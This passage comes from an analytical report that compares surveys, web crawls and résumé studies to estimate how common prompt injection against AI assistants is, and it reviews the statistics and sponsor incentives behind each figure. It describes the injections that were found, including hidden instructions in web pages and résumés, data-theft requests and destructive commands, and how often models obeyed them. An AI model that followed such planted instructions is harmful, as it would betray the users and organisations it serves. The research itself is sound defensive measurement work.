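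Proofpoint, which sells protection for email and AI tools, obtained a much higher figure from a larger sample. In January 2026 it surveyed more than 1,400 full-time security professionals in 12 countries and 20 industries, and 42% had experienced "a suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident" (Proofpoint, 2026). This figure can include false alarms, and Proofpoint does not report prompt injection separately. Only 53% of the organisations with an AI-related incident reported exposure through AI systems themselves, compared with 67% through email, which suggests that "AI-related" also covered attacks made with AI, such as AI-written phishing.

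According to the headline of Proofpoint's announcement, half of organisations had AI incidents despite having security controls for AI. That is half of the 63% of organisations that had such controls, so about 32% of all respondents' organisations had both controls and an incident. Roughly another 10% had an incident but no controls, which is a little over a quarter of the 37% without controls. If Proofpoint used "controls" in the same sense throughout, organisations with controls reported incidents almost twice as often as those without. Controls are unlikely to cause incidents, but they help people notice them, and some organisations will have bought controls after an incident.

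The figure is even higher in DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026), where 78% of organisations had experienced an AI-related security incident or identified an AI-related vulnerability. The share ranged from 65% in manufacturing to 83% in science and technology. DigiCert sells digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. The research firm Propeller Insights conducted the survey for DigiCert in May 2026, questioning 1,001 IT and cybersecurity decision makers (500 in the US, 251 in the UK and 250 in Australia).

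The 78% covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so it would include both a company that found and fixed an injection weakness in its own tests and a company that lost customer records. The headline of the survey's press release (DigiCert, 2026) nevertheless describes them all as "Reporting Incidents", and DigiCert gives no separate figures for incidents and vulnerabilities. DigiCert and Proofpoint also don't state the period their figures cover, so some of the events may be more than a year old.

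The highest figure comes from a survey by AvePoint, which sells software for managing company data. Of the 750 enterprise leaders it surveyed in the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 88.4% reported at least one AI-related security incident at their organisation in the past year (Mitchell, 2026, *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds*). In the same survey, 21.1% could not determine whether their staff were using unapproved tools to build AI agents, so the 88.4% may miss incidents in tools that the organisation did not know it had.

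None of these totals can be converted into a rate of prompt injection. Georgian's survey suggests that injection may account for a small part of them, since 55% of its respondents reported an AI incident of some kind and 14% reported an injection or jailbreak, about a quarter of those with any incident. But Georgian's list included hallucinations and compliance violations, which a survey of security incidents might leave out, so the proportion could be different for Proofpoint and AvePoint.

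### Breaches and what they cost

The strictest of the surveys is the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses it. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Ponemon based it on interviews, and the organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries (SecureWorld, 2026).

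More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. The earlier edition covered 600 organisations, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, so the number with an AI breach rose from about 78 to about 126. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large in samples of this size, provided Ponemon recruited organisations the same way both times. More organisations also had AI systems in the later period, so the rise does not mean that each system had become easier to break into.

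Every organisation in IBM's study had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations, not of all organisations. If half of all organisations had a breach in a given year, for example, and the study represented them well, about one in ten would have had a breach involving its AI. The study does not measure how many organisations avoid breaches, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of all organisations affected.

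IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes many of the AI breaches to familiar weaknesses in the systems around the model. Compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data) caused 27%, and incorrectly configured cloud services caused another 27%. Open-source models and models from outside vendors had similar rates of incidents. SecureWorld concludes that the main danger to a company's AI isn't "someone jailbroke our chatbot".

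That is a fair reading of the causes, but it does not show that injection was rare, because IBM's lists of causes and attack types classify the same incidents in different ways. A compromised plug-in can feed injected text to a model, as an email can, so the same incident could be listed with plug-ins as its cause and prompt injection as its type.

Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI. That figure needs a comparison, because IBM found that only 40% of organisations in the study used such controls on AI models and data. If both figures use the same definition, about half of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked controls. The gap between half and 92% is still large, and may exist because access controls prevent some breaches or keep them small. It may also exist because organisations that have just investigated a breach are more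 likely to judge their controls inadequate.

IBM's study also gives the only figure in these surveys that concerns prompt injection alone: incidents led to average losses of $5.89 million. Only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, was more expensive, at $6.07 million. The average for all breaches in the study was $4.99 million. Joos (2026) gives averages of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for those without it, so prompt injection incidents cost $1.19 million more on average than incidents without AI.

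Neither IBM's press release nor its article gives the number of cases behind the $5.89 million average, or the share of AI breaches that were prompt injections. The study included about 126 AI breaches, involving several types of attack, so the number of prompt injections could be small. If a fifth of the breaches, about 25, were prompt injections, a single one that cost $30 million more than the others would raise the average by $1.2 million, enough to account for the whole cost gap between prompt injections and breaches without AI.

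Even if the $5.89 million average were exact, it would apply only to injections that led to a breach serious enough for the study to include. The average leaves out attempts that a filter blocked or that made a chatbot swear at a customer, which cost far less. Multiplying it by the number of organisations in Gartner's 32% would therefore give a meaningless total.

IBM's more prominent finding, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", refers to attacks in which criminals used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. It is separate from the 21% whose own AI was the target.

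### The results side by side

| Level | Survey | Respondents | Survey period or publication | What they reported | Share | What the figure covers besides injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, successful or not | Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | March–May 2025 | Attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% | Possibly jailbreaks |
| Attack, successful or not | Gartner | The same 302 | March–May 2025 | Attack on generative AI infrastructure | 29% | Other attacks on AI systems |
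| Attack or incident | BCG, as reported by EconoTimes | 1,000 senior leaders | Published December 2026 | Manipulation of their own AI systems | 21% | Poisoning |
| Incident | Georgian | 252 technical decision makers at software companies | March–April 2026 | Prompt injection or jailbreak | 14% | Jailbreaks |
| Incident | Lakera | 183 people working on AI or its security | June–August 2025 | Generative AI security incident | 15% | Data leakage, biased outputs and others |
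| Incident, suspected or confirmed | Proofpoint | Over 1,400 security professionals | January 2026 | AI-related incident | 42% | All other AI-related incidents |
| Incident | AvePoint, as reported by Mitchell | 750 enterprise leaders | Published July 2026 | AI-related security incident | 88.4% | All other AI-related incidents |
| Incident or known weakness | DigiCert | 1,001 IT and security decision makers | May 2026 | AI-related incident or vulnerability | 78% | All other incidents, and weaknesses nobody attacked |
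| Breach | IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Breach of AI models or applications | 21% | Model inversion and other attacks on AI |

### Incidents per application

All of these surveys count organisations, or respondents answering for them. A large company may run dozens of AI applications, and one incident in any of them is enough for a "yes". In April 2026, Gartner (2026) published estimates for individual applications instead. It estimated that 3% of enterprise generative AI applications had at least one major security incident a year in 2025, and predicted that 15% would by 2029. It expected the share with at least five minor incidents a year to rise from 9% in 2025 to 25% by 2028.

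Gartner bases the forecast largely on the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It argues that MCP's designers put ease of use ahead of security, so mistakes can occur in ordinary use. The risk is greatest where an agent can reach sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate externally, a combination that EchoLeak exploited in Copilot. Prompt injection is only one cause of the incidents in the forecast. Others include faults in third-party components and agents that reveal data while helping users.

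A rate of 3% per application can be compatible with a much higher rate per organisation. If each application has a probability *p* of a major incident in a year, and incidents in different applications are independent, an organisation with *n* applications has at least one with this probability:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At the 2025 rate of 3%, an organisation with four applications would have an 11% chance of a major incident in a year, and one with ten would have a 26% chance. At the predicted 15%, those chances would rise to 48% and 80%. Four is a modest number, since 75% of the organisations in DigiCert's survey had deployed at least that many AI-powered systems in the previous six months. However, applications in the same company often share a model, a login system and a security team, so their incidents tend to happen together, and fewer organisations would be affected than the formula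 implies.

Gartner's announcement does not define major or minor incidents or explain how Gartner arrived at the 2025 starting figures, so the 3% and 9% are better treated as Gartner's estimates than as a separate measurement to compare with the surveys.

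## Why do the surveys give such different answers?

Georgian, BCG and Gartner reported figures from 14% to 32%, but in Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot*, 76% of respondents said their organisation had already had a prompt injection incident. Harness, which sells tools for building and securing software, commissioned the survey of 500 security practitioners and decision-makers. Chance can't explain such a large gap between the surveys. Respondents counted different things and worked in different kinds of organisation, and many could not see much of what happened to their AI systems.

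### What the 76% measures

Kiteworks, which sells secure file-sharing software, describes the 76% in its article *AI Security Threats Surge* as the share of organisations whose "primary AI security concern" was prompt injection. That cannot be right, because the article also gives 66% for vulnerable model code and 65% for jailbreaking, and an organisation can have only one primary concern. Harness's own report lists all three as incidents that enterprises have "already experienced", as does its press release, Harness (2025), so the 76% measures reported experience rather than concern.

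It is less clear whether the Harness survey measures successful attacks, because Harness describes the category as manipulating prompts "to insert malicious code or extract sensitive information" without stating whether the attempt had to work. Harness also gives no time limit, whereas Gartner and Georgian asked about the previous 12 months.

Harness's other results give some reason for caution. It lists six kinds of incident, from jailbreaks to users running up excessive computing costs, and the shares all fall between 63% and 76%. Georgian's shares for four kinds of incident vary more, from 14% to 40%. Harness also reports high agreement with some colourful statements. For example, 72% agreed that shadow AI (AI that staff use without the security team's knowledge) was "a gaping chasm in their security posture". People tend to agree with statements put to them, which survey researchers call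 acquiescence bias. If Harness asked about incidents in a similar way, this bias may have raised all six figures.

### What counts as an event

A survey's result can more than triple depending on how serious an event must be to count. For Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers answered a question about vulnerabilities in AI-written code, not prompt injection. Of these, 20% reported a serious incident and another 49% a minor issue, so the same answers could support a headline figure of 20% or 69%. A similar threshold separates the incidents Georgian counted from the attacks Gartner counted.

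Some survey categories are so broad that, read literally, they include incidents that don't involve AI, such as a stolen laptop. For example, Kiteworks found that 80% of organisations had at least one "security or AI-related incident" in the past year, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026).

The meaning of "exposure" varies especially widely. SecureWorld's *99% of Organizations Expose Sensitive Data to AI Tools, Report Shows* covers a Varonis analysis, which found that AI tools could reach sensitive data at 99% of the organisations it examined because of faulty settings and loose permissions. Data can be exposed in this sense without being leaked. In November 2026, BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, reported a narrower kind of exposure in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure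 through AI tools* (McCague, 2026).

BlackFog's 47% measures data exposure rather than attacks and, like BCG's exposure figure, can include incidents with no attacker. It includes an unknown number of injections and misses those that expose no data, such as one that only falsifies a summary. It therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many organisations suffered an injection.

BlackFog's figure is also well above the 32% of BCG's respondents who reported exposure through their own AI tools or data pipelines. Much of the difference may come from which tools each survey counted. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 77% of the affected organisations said a company-approved tool was involved. That is about 36% of all respondents, only four points above BCG's figure, and chance could explain the remaining gap. This comparison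 assumes that BCG's respondents took "their own AI tools" to mean approved ones.

Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, gives Mitchell's 77% as a share of incidents rather than of organisations. An organisation that had ten exposures, only one of them through an approved tool, would belong in Mitchell's 77%, but nine of its ten incidents would fall outside Coker's. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also seems to narrow Gartner's category. It gives what appears to be Gartner's 32% as the share reporting "an AI prompt injection attack", although Gartner's category was prompt-based attacks and could include jailbreaks.

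### Who is in the sample, and who answers

Some of the gap between Harness's 76% and Lakera's 15% comes from differences in who was surveyed. All of Harness's respondents were responsible for securing applications built around AI, while fewer than half of Lakera's worked at organisations that were already implementing generative AI. Organisations without AI applications cannot suffer attacks on them. This does not explain the whole gap, because even among the implementing organisations Lakera's figure was at most about a third.

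Company size matters for a similar reason. BlackFog surveyed only companies with more than 500 employees, which have more staff and systems than smaller firms, so at least one incident is more likely. Its 47% is probably too high for small firms.

The people answering also differ. Snyk's *The Secure Path to AI-Powered Development* reports that 33% of developers had already been targeted by a prompt injection attack. This doesn't confirm Gartner's similar figure of 32%, because Snyk counts individual developers and Gartner counts organisations. As with a company that has several applications, the risk accumulates: if the risks were independent, a team of ten developers would have a 98% chance of including at least one target. Colleagues share tools and code, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 33%.

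A security engineer may see every attempt that a filter blocks, while a senior leader in the same company hears only about the ones someone thought worth reporting. Attitudes also vary by rank. SecurityBrief reports that in an earlier BlackFog survey of employees, 69% of those at president or C-level (chief executives and other top officers) believed speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. The survey measured opinions, not incidents, but the gap is a reason not to compare BCG's senior leaders directly with Harness's practitioners.

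### What an organisation is able to notice

In Harness's survey, 62% of respondents said they had no way to tell where their organisation used language models, and 76% reported a prompt injection incident. If everyone answered both questions, at least 38% were in both groups. This is possible because a team can catch an attack on one application without knowing about the others. But those respondents could not have known how many attacks they missed, and the 24% who reported no incident could not all have been sure they had avoided one.

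Organisations may also overestimate how much of their AI they can see. In another survey, 90% of more than 650 senior cybersecurity leaders said they had visibility into their organisation's AI, yet 59% had confirmed or suspected shadow AI, according to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026). At least 49% therefore claimed visibility despite confirmed or suspected shadow AI.

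An organisation can know which AI tools its employees use without knowing what those tools did with its data. Mitchell reports that 62% of BlackFog's respondents could identify the users or departments sending data to AI tools, but only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left. For 56%, agents acting for employees fell outside existing controls. An organisation without records might learn of a leak from a customer or a journalist. Otherwise, it would probably answer "no" in good faith when a survey asks about leaks. A zero-click attack such as EchoLeak is even easier to miss, because the employee sees at most a broken image.

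False alarms, on the other hand, raise the figures. Detectors sometimes flag harmless text, and a respondent may count an authorised security test, an employee's joke or an AI-written phishing email as prompt injection.

### Sampling error and reporting error

Surveys usually come with a margin of error, which covers only the luck of who ended up in the sample. If a share *r* of *n* randomly chosen respondents say yes, the usual 95% margin is:

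```
1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n )
```

Gartner's 32% of 302 people has a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, or a range of about 27% to 37%. BCG's 21% of 1,000 has a margin of 2.5 points, or a range of about 18.5% to 23.5%. Harness's 76% of 500 has a range of about 72% to 80%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone cannot explain the differences between the surveys. The ranges also assume random samples, which is generous. Lakera, for example, found some of its respondents among players of its own game.

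The margin leaves out mistakes in the answers themselves. Let *p* be the true share of organisations that suffered an attack, *s* the chance that an attacked organisation knows it and says so, and *f* the chance that an organisation with no attack wrongly says yes. The share that a survey reports is then:

```
r = s·p + f·(1 − p)        so        p = (r − f) / (s − f)
```

If attacked organisations notice 60% of the time and 5% of the others wrongly report an attack, a reported 32% means that 49% were really attacked. If attacked organisations notice 90% of the time but 20% of the others wrongly report an attack, the same 32% means that only 17% were. These values of *s* and *f* are illustrative, since none of the surveys measured them, but they are not extreme. They leave a range of 32 points, about three times as wide as the range from sampling error. Quadrupling the number of respondents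 would halve the sampling error but would not narrow this range, because the larger sample would have the same trouble noticing attacks.

Under the formula, Harness's 76% is also a weighted average of *s* and *f*, so either attacked organisations recognised the attack at least 76% of the time (*s*), or organisations with no attack wrongly reported one at least that often (*f*). The first seems optimistic for subtle attacks, since most respondents could not tell where their organisation used models. It is much easier to believe if respondents counted every crude attempt, such as a customer telling a chatbot to ignore its rules. The most likely explanation of the 76% is therefore a low threshold for an "incident", perhaps combined with some acquiescence bias.

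### What the sponsor sells

Almost every organisation that publishes these surveys sells something that a worrying result would help to sell. Harness, which sells software for much of this work, recommends that companies discover new AI components, monitor them in real time, test applications against AI-specific threats and protect them once they are in use (Harness, 2025). BlackFog launched a product with "seven layers of prompt protection" on 30 September 2026 (Robb, 2026, *BlackFog Launches ADX Vision 2.0*). Five weeks later it published the 47% figure, and its founder, Darren Williams, argued that written policies were not enough and that businesses needed technical controls to stop data leaving.

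None of this requires dishonest data. Harness hired an independent firm, Sapio Research, to conduct its survey. But a sponsor can still influence the result by choosing whom to survey, how broadly to define an incident, and which number to put in the headline. Sponsors may also leave surveys with dull results unpublished, which would make the published figures lean high even if each survey were sound.

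However, sponsor interest doesn't predict the size of a survey's figure very well. The question a vendor asked is usually a better guide than the product it sells. Lakera sells protection against prompt injection, so it has about as direct an interest as any company here, yet its figure of 15% is one of the lowest. Vendors can also be careful with other organisations' figures. Aona, which sells monitoring of employees' AI use, warns in *AI Security Statistics 2026* (2026) that IBM's percentages do not apply to every enterprise.

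### Worry and experience

The attacks people worry about can differ widely from the ones they encounter. Kiteworks' mistake with the 76% is easy to make because worry and experience seem likely to go together. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 55% had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year, more than any other attack, but only a quarter listed it among their top concerns. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49%, and prompt injection worried only 11%, or about 23 people.

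Mike Loukides, O'Reilly's vice-president of content strategy, suspects that phishing causes little worry because it is familiar, since employees train for it and filters catch much of it. The subtitle of O'Reilly's article on the survey, *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026), gives skills gaps the same prominence as threats and tools. O'Reilly sells training, so this emphasis suits its business.

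In O'Reilly's survey, fewer than half as many respondents worried about AI phishing as had experienced it. In Georgian's, more respondents worried about prompt injection than had experienced it. Worry can be more or less common than experience, so the share of organisations that fear an attack does not show how many have suffered one. This means neither O'Reilly's 11% nor Georgian's 28% shows whether prompt injection is rare or common.

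The two figures for worry also come from different samples and questions. Georgian asked software companies about their top worry over AI agents, while O'Reilly asked people in security about AI risks more generally. O'Reilly appears to have used a web form titled *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which screens respondents with a single question about whether cybersecurity is part of their job. Someone who manages passwords at a company with no AI assistant would qualify, but would have little reason to worry about prompt injection.

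Some surveys measure how prepared companies feel rather than how often they are attacked. The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders about cyber threats, and their companies felt least prepared for attacks on AI systems (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). A company can feel unprepared for an attack because it has never had one.

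### What surveys can still show

Surveys are one of the few ways to learn about incidents that organisations keep private. A scan of public web pages cannot find an injected email in a company's mailbox, and public databases contain only what someone chose to report. The number of private incidents may be large. BlackFog estimated that only one in nine ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment) became public in the first quarter of 2026, according to the summary attached to Robb's announcement. Ransomware is hard to hide because it often stops a business from working. A quiet leak through an assistant should be easier to keep private, but a security team may still report it in an anonymous survey.

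A survey can also show a trend even when its level is wrong. If *s* and *f* stay the same from one year to the next, the formula gives:

```
change in r = (s − f) × change in p
```

If two surveys ask the same question of the same kind of respondent, and respondents are equally good at noticing attacks both times, the share of organisations reporting an attack rises only when the true share does. This also requires attacked organisations to be more likely than others to report an attack.

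Of the changes in these surveys, IBM's rise from 13% to 21% is the most likely to reflect such a trend. The eight-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about four points. The survey design also changed little, with samples of almost the same size from consecutive 12-month periods.

IBM may have changed its survey question. IBM (2025) refers to "breaches of AI models or applications", while its 2026 release refers to a breach "targeting" them. The later phrase is slightly broader, because an attacker can target a model without getting into it. But the question may be the same, with only the wording of the release different.

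Organisations were probably not equally good at noticing AI breaches in both years. IBM first studied AI security in its 2025 edition, when 8% of organisations were unsure whether their AI had been compromised, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. Adding them to the 13% who knew of a breach gives 21%, the same share that IBM reported a year later. If all the unsure organisations had in fact had an AI breach, and similar organisations could tell a year later, the reported share would have risen by eight points with no increase in breaches. That is an extreme case, and some of the rise is probably real, but IBM's two figures cannot show how much of it came from better detection.

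Both figures also include attacks on AI other than prompt injection. They are shares of breached organisations, so they would rise if other kinds of breach became rarer, even if the number of AI breaches stayed the same.

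## How much prompt injection turns up in web pages, documents and incident records?

Researchers can also search web pages and documents for prompt injection, which doesn't rely on anyone's memory of an attack. The largest search of the public web with a published count found it on about one page in 124,000. About one in 100 résumés in another collection contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening, but only about one in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction. Neither search covered company email, the route EchoLeak used.

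These are counts of injections that exist. An attack succeeds only if an assistant reads the text and follows the instructions in it, and there is much less evidence about those two steps.

### Searching the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Running a detection model over every page would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They took these from published attacks and added variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns.

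The phrases matched 27,860 times. Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. To sort them, the researchers extracted the text around each match, grouped similar cases and reviewed the groups by hand, opening pages in a browser where the purpose was unclear. They accepted every match in HTTP headers without this review, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. HTTP headers are technical information that a web server sends before a page and that browsers never display.

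After this review, 12,075 injections remained, or 43% of the matches. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The extra cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they retrieved only the servers that matched their phrases.

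There are far more pages with injections than people placing them. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common one, which tells a model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, which asks for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and other user posts. Even that small share matters to companies, because a stranger's comment can put an injection on a site the company trusts.

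Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in the archived copy. This does not show how fast the practice is growing, because the comparison excluded pages whose owners had removed an injection by October 2025.

### Pranks, deterrents and attacks

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

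| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but most of it targets crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. A publisher who makes a crawler return random numbers may just want it to stop copying the site. Attempts to steal data make up fewer than one in 1,000 injections, and another 157 contain destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Both kinds mainly target customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records and internal systems.

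In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture in several editions of Common Crawl. It also searched for typical phrases first, then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to rank higher in AI search, or deterrents to AI crawlers. One deterrent sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google considered its example of file deletion unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

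Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If Google counted pages, a few site owners could have caused the whole rise, since one owner can add the same line to hundreds of pages. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google did not explain whether it allowed for that. The rise is some evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it is a weak basis for a forecast.

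Security companies describe prompt injection in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, calls it "actively weaponized". Data destruction was the aim of 14.2% of the injections in Unit 42's telemetry, whereas destructive commands made up 1% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. The most common delivery method in Unit 42's telemetry was visible plain text, at 37.8%, while 87% of the injections in the academic study were invisible to human visitors. Much of this difference in visibility probably comes from the headers, which account for half of the academic collection and are not among the delivery methods that Unit 42 lists.

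Unit 42 does not give the total number of injections, so its 14.2% could represent a dozen pages or several thousand. It also rates severity by an injection's intended effect. A page with an instruction for AI assistants to delete their databases counts as "critical", even if no assistant that reads the page has access to a database.

The most purposeful of Unit 42's cases was a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in various ways, meant to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unlike the site owners who ask for random numbers, its author was clearly trying to make money by fooling a particular kind of AI system. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use. It describes earlier real-world cases as mostly minor, such as résumés with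 "hire me" prompts and attempts to promote websites, which Pillar Security had documented in 2025.

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a shorter list, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten injections on live websites, including a request for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal and a request for a secret access key. Others look more like jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn. The site with the PayPal request is also among Unit 42's twelve published cases, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

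Sewani reads template reuse as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse but concluded only that the practice was becoming routine, because their data showed no coordination. People also copy jokes and anti-crawler tricks from one another, which would produce the same kind of reuse. Forcepoint calls the ten injections "working attacks" on a marketing page, but Sewani's post reports no test in which an assistant obeyed one.

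### From a web page to an obeyed instruction

An injection on a public page has no effect unless an assistant receives it. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which reach a model only if the assistant's software passes on the server's full response rather than just the page's text or HTML. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so an assistant that reads only the top few search results will probably encounter fewer than the average suggests.

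Attackers can raise the odds that an agent visits their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns whose operators pushed their pages up the search rankings. One set of pages posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. These cases are closer to a real threat than hidden text on a personal website, because the attackers worked to get an agent to visit.

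Injections in documents can also fail. Search Engine Journal describes a court filing with hidden text. Elliott, who wrote it, called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The attempt failed, but the court still treated it as misconduct because of its intent. A search of court documents would count this failed injection like any other.

To find out whether models obey, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection, each with its web page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials:

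| Form of the page | Share of trials in which the model obeyed |
|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% |
| HTML code | 1.1% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% |

Small models that received plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of 8%. Closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 trials across all four forms. The researchers think HTML helps because it shows the model that a passage is hidden, whereas plain text makes the same passage look like part of the article. Some of the apparent resistance was due to errors, which ended about a quarter of the trials with the full response, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

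The plain-text rate may also be too low. If some of the 100 injections came from headers or code comments, stripping a page down to its text would have removed them, so the models could not have followed them.

Multiplying the share of pages with an injection by the plain-text rate gives a rough idea of the risk from ordinary browsing:

```
(9,676 / 1,200,000,000) × 0.039 ≈ 1 in 3 million
```

An assistant that read pages at random would therefore follow an injection about once in three million pages, and the most likely result would be a nonsensical summary. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because assistants don't read pages at random and the tests weighted rare and common injections equally.

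The estimate also applies only to the crude injections that people have left on the web so far. Most are fixed text, not adapted to any particular assistant. By contrast, Ye and colleagues' imitations of a trusted source worked in most attempts. The low success rate on the web therefore reflects unskilled authors at least as much as resistant models. The tests covered only summaries, so they do not show whether an agent with tools would have taken a harmful action.

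### Hidden text in résumés

Job applications provide the closest thing to a measurement of prompt injection inside a business process. Applicants have an obvious motive to influence the result and good reason to expect that software will read what they submit. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and the other 113,405 came from employers' own application systems and went back to 2019.

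The detector first uses simple rules to find text that a human reader could not see, such as tiny type or white letters on a white page. A language model then classifies each hidden passage as a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés (1.03%), with similar rates in the two collections (1.19% and 0.91%).

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection. It is deceptive, but it doesn't tell the model to do anything, and it would work just as well on a keyword search. Applicants were already doing it in 2019, before screening with language models became common.

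Applying the published percentages to each collection gives about 140 résumés with a hidden instruction, such as an order to recommend the candidate. That is about one résumé in 1,400, still almost 90 times the share of web pages with an injection. The comparison is loose because the résumé detector looked for any hidden text, while the web search matched only known phrases. Even so, it suggests that averages for the whole web are a poor guide to processes in which outsiders gain by deceiving the software.

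In the longer collection, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. In the applicant-matching product, the estimated number of such résumés still grew because more people applied.

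Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, because nobody has read all the résumés that the detector passed. To check for missed cases, they ran a second detector, which compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. Of the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, 61,151 passed both. The researchers read 100 of those and found no hidden text.

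A random sample of 100 is too small to rule out many missed cases. If 3% of the résumés that the main detector passed contained hidden text, a sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in 20. That 3% would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the 793 the detector flagged, so the true rate could be several times higher than 1%.

But the detector also flags some harmless résumés. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86% of the résumés it flagged were attempts at manipulation, and the rest contained things like decorative text or fragments of watermarks. Removing these false alarms lowers the overall rate from 1.03% to about 0.9%, which is a safer minimum.

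These findings don't show whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live screening systems, partly to avoid harming applicants.

### CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

Incident records start from an event that someone noticed, so they reflect actual harm more closely than searches for suspicious text do. The best-known figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which announced in February 2026 that adversaries had exploited generative AI tools "at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts. This seems to mean that the organizations' assistants had read an email or web page containing malicious instructions.

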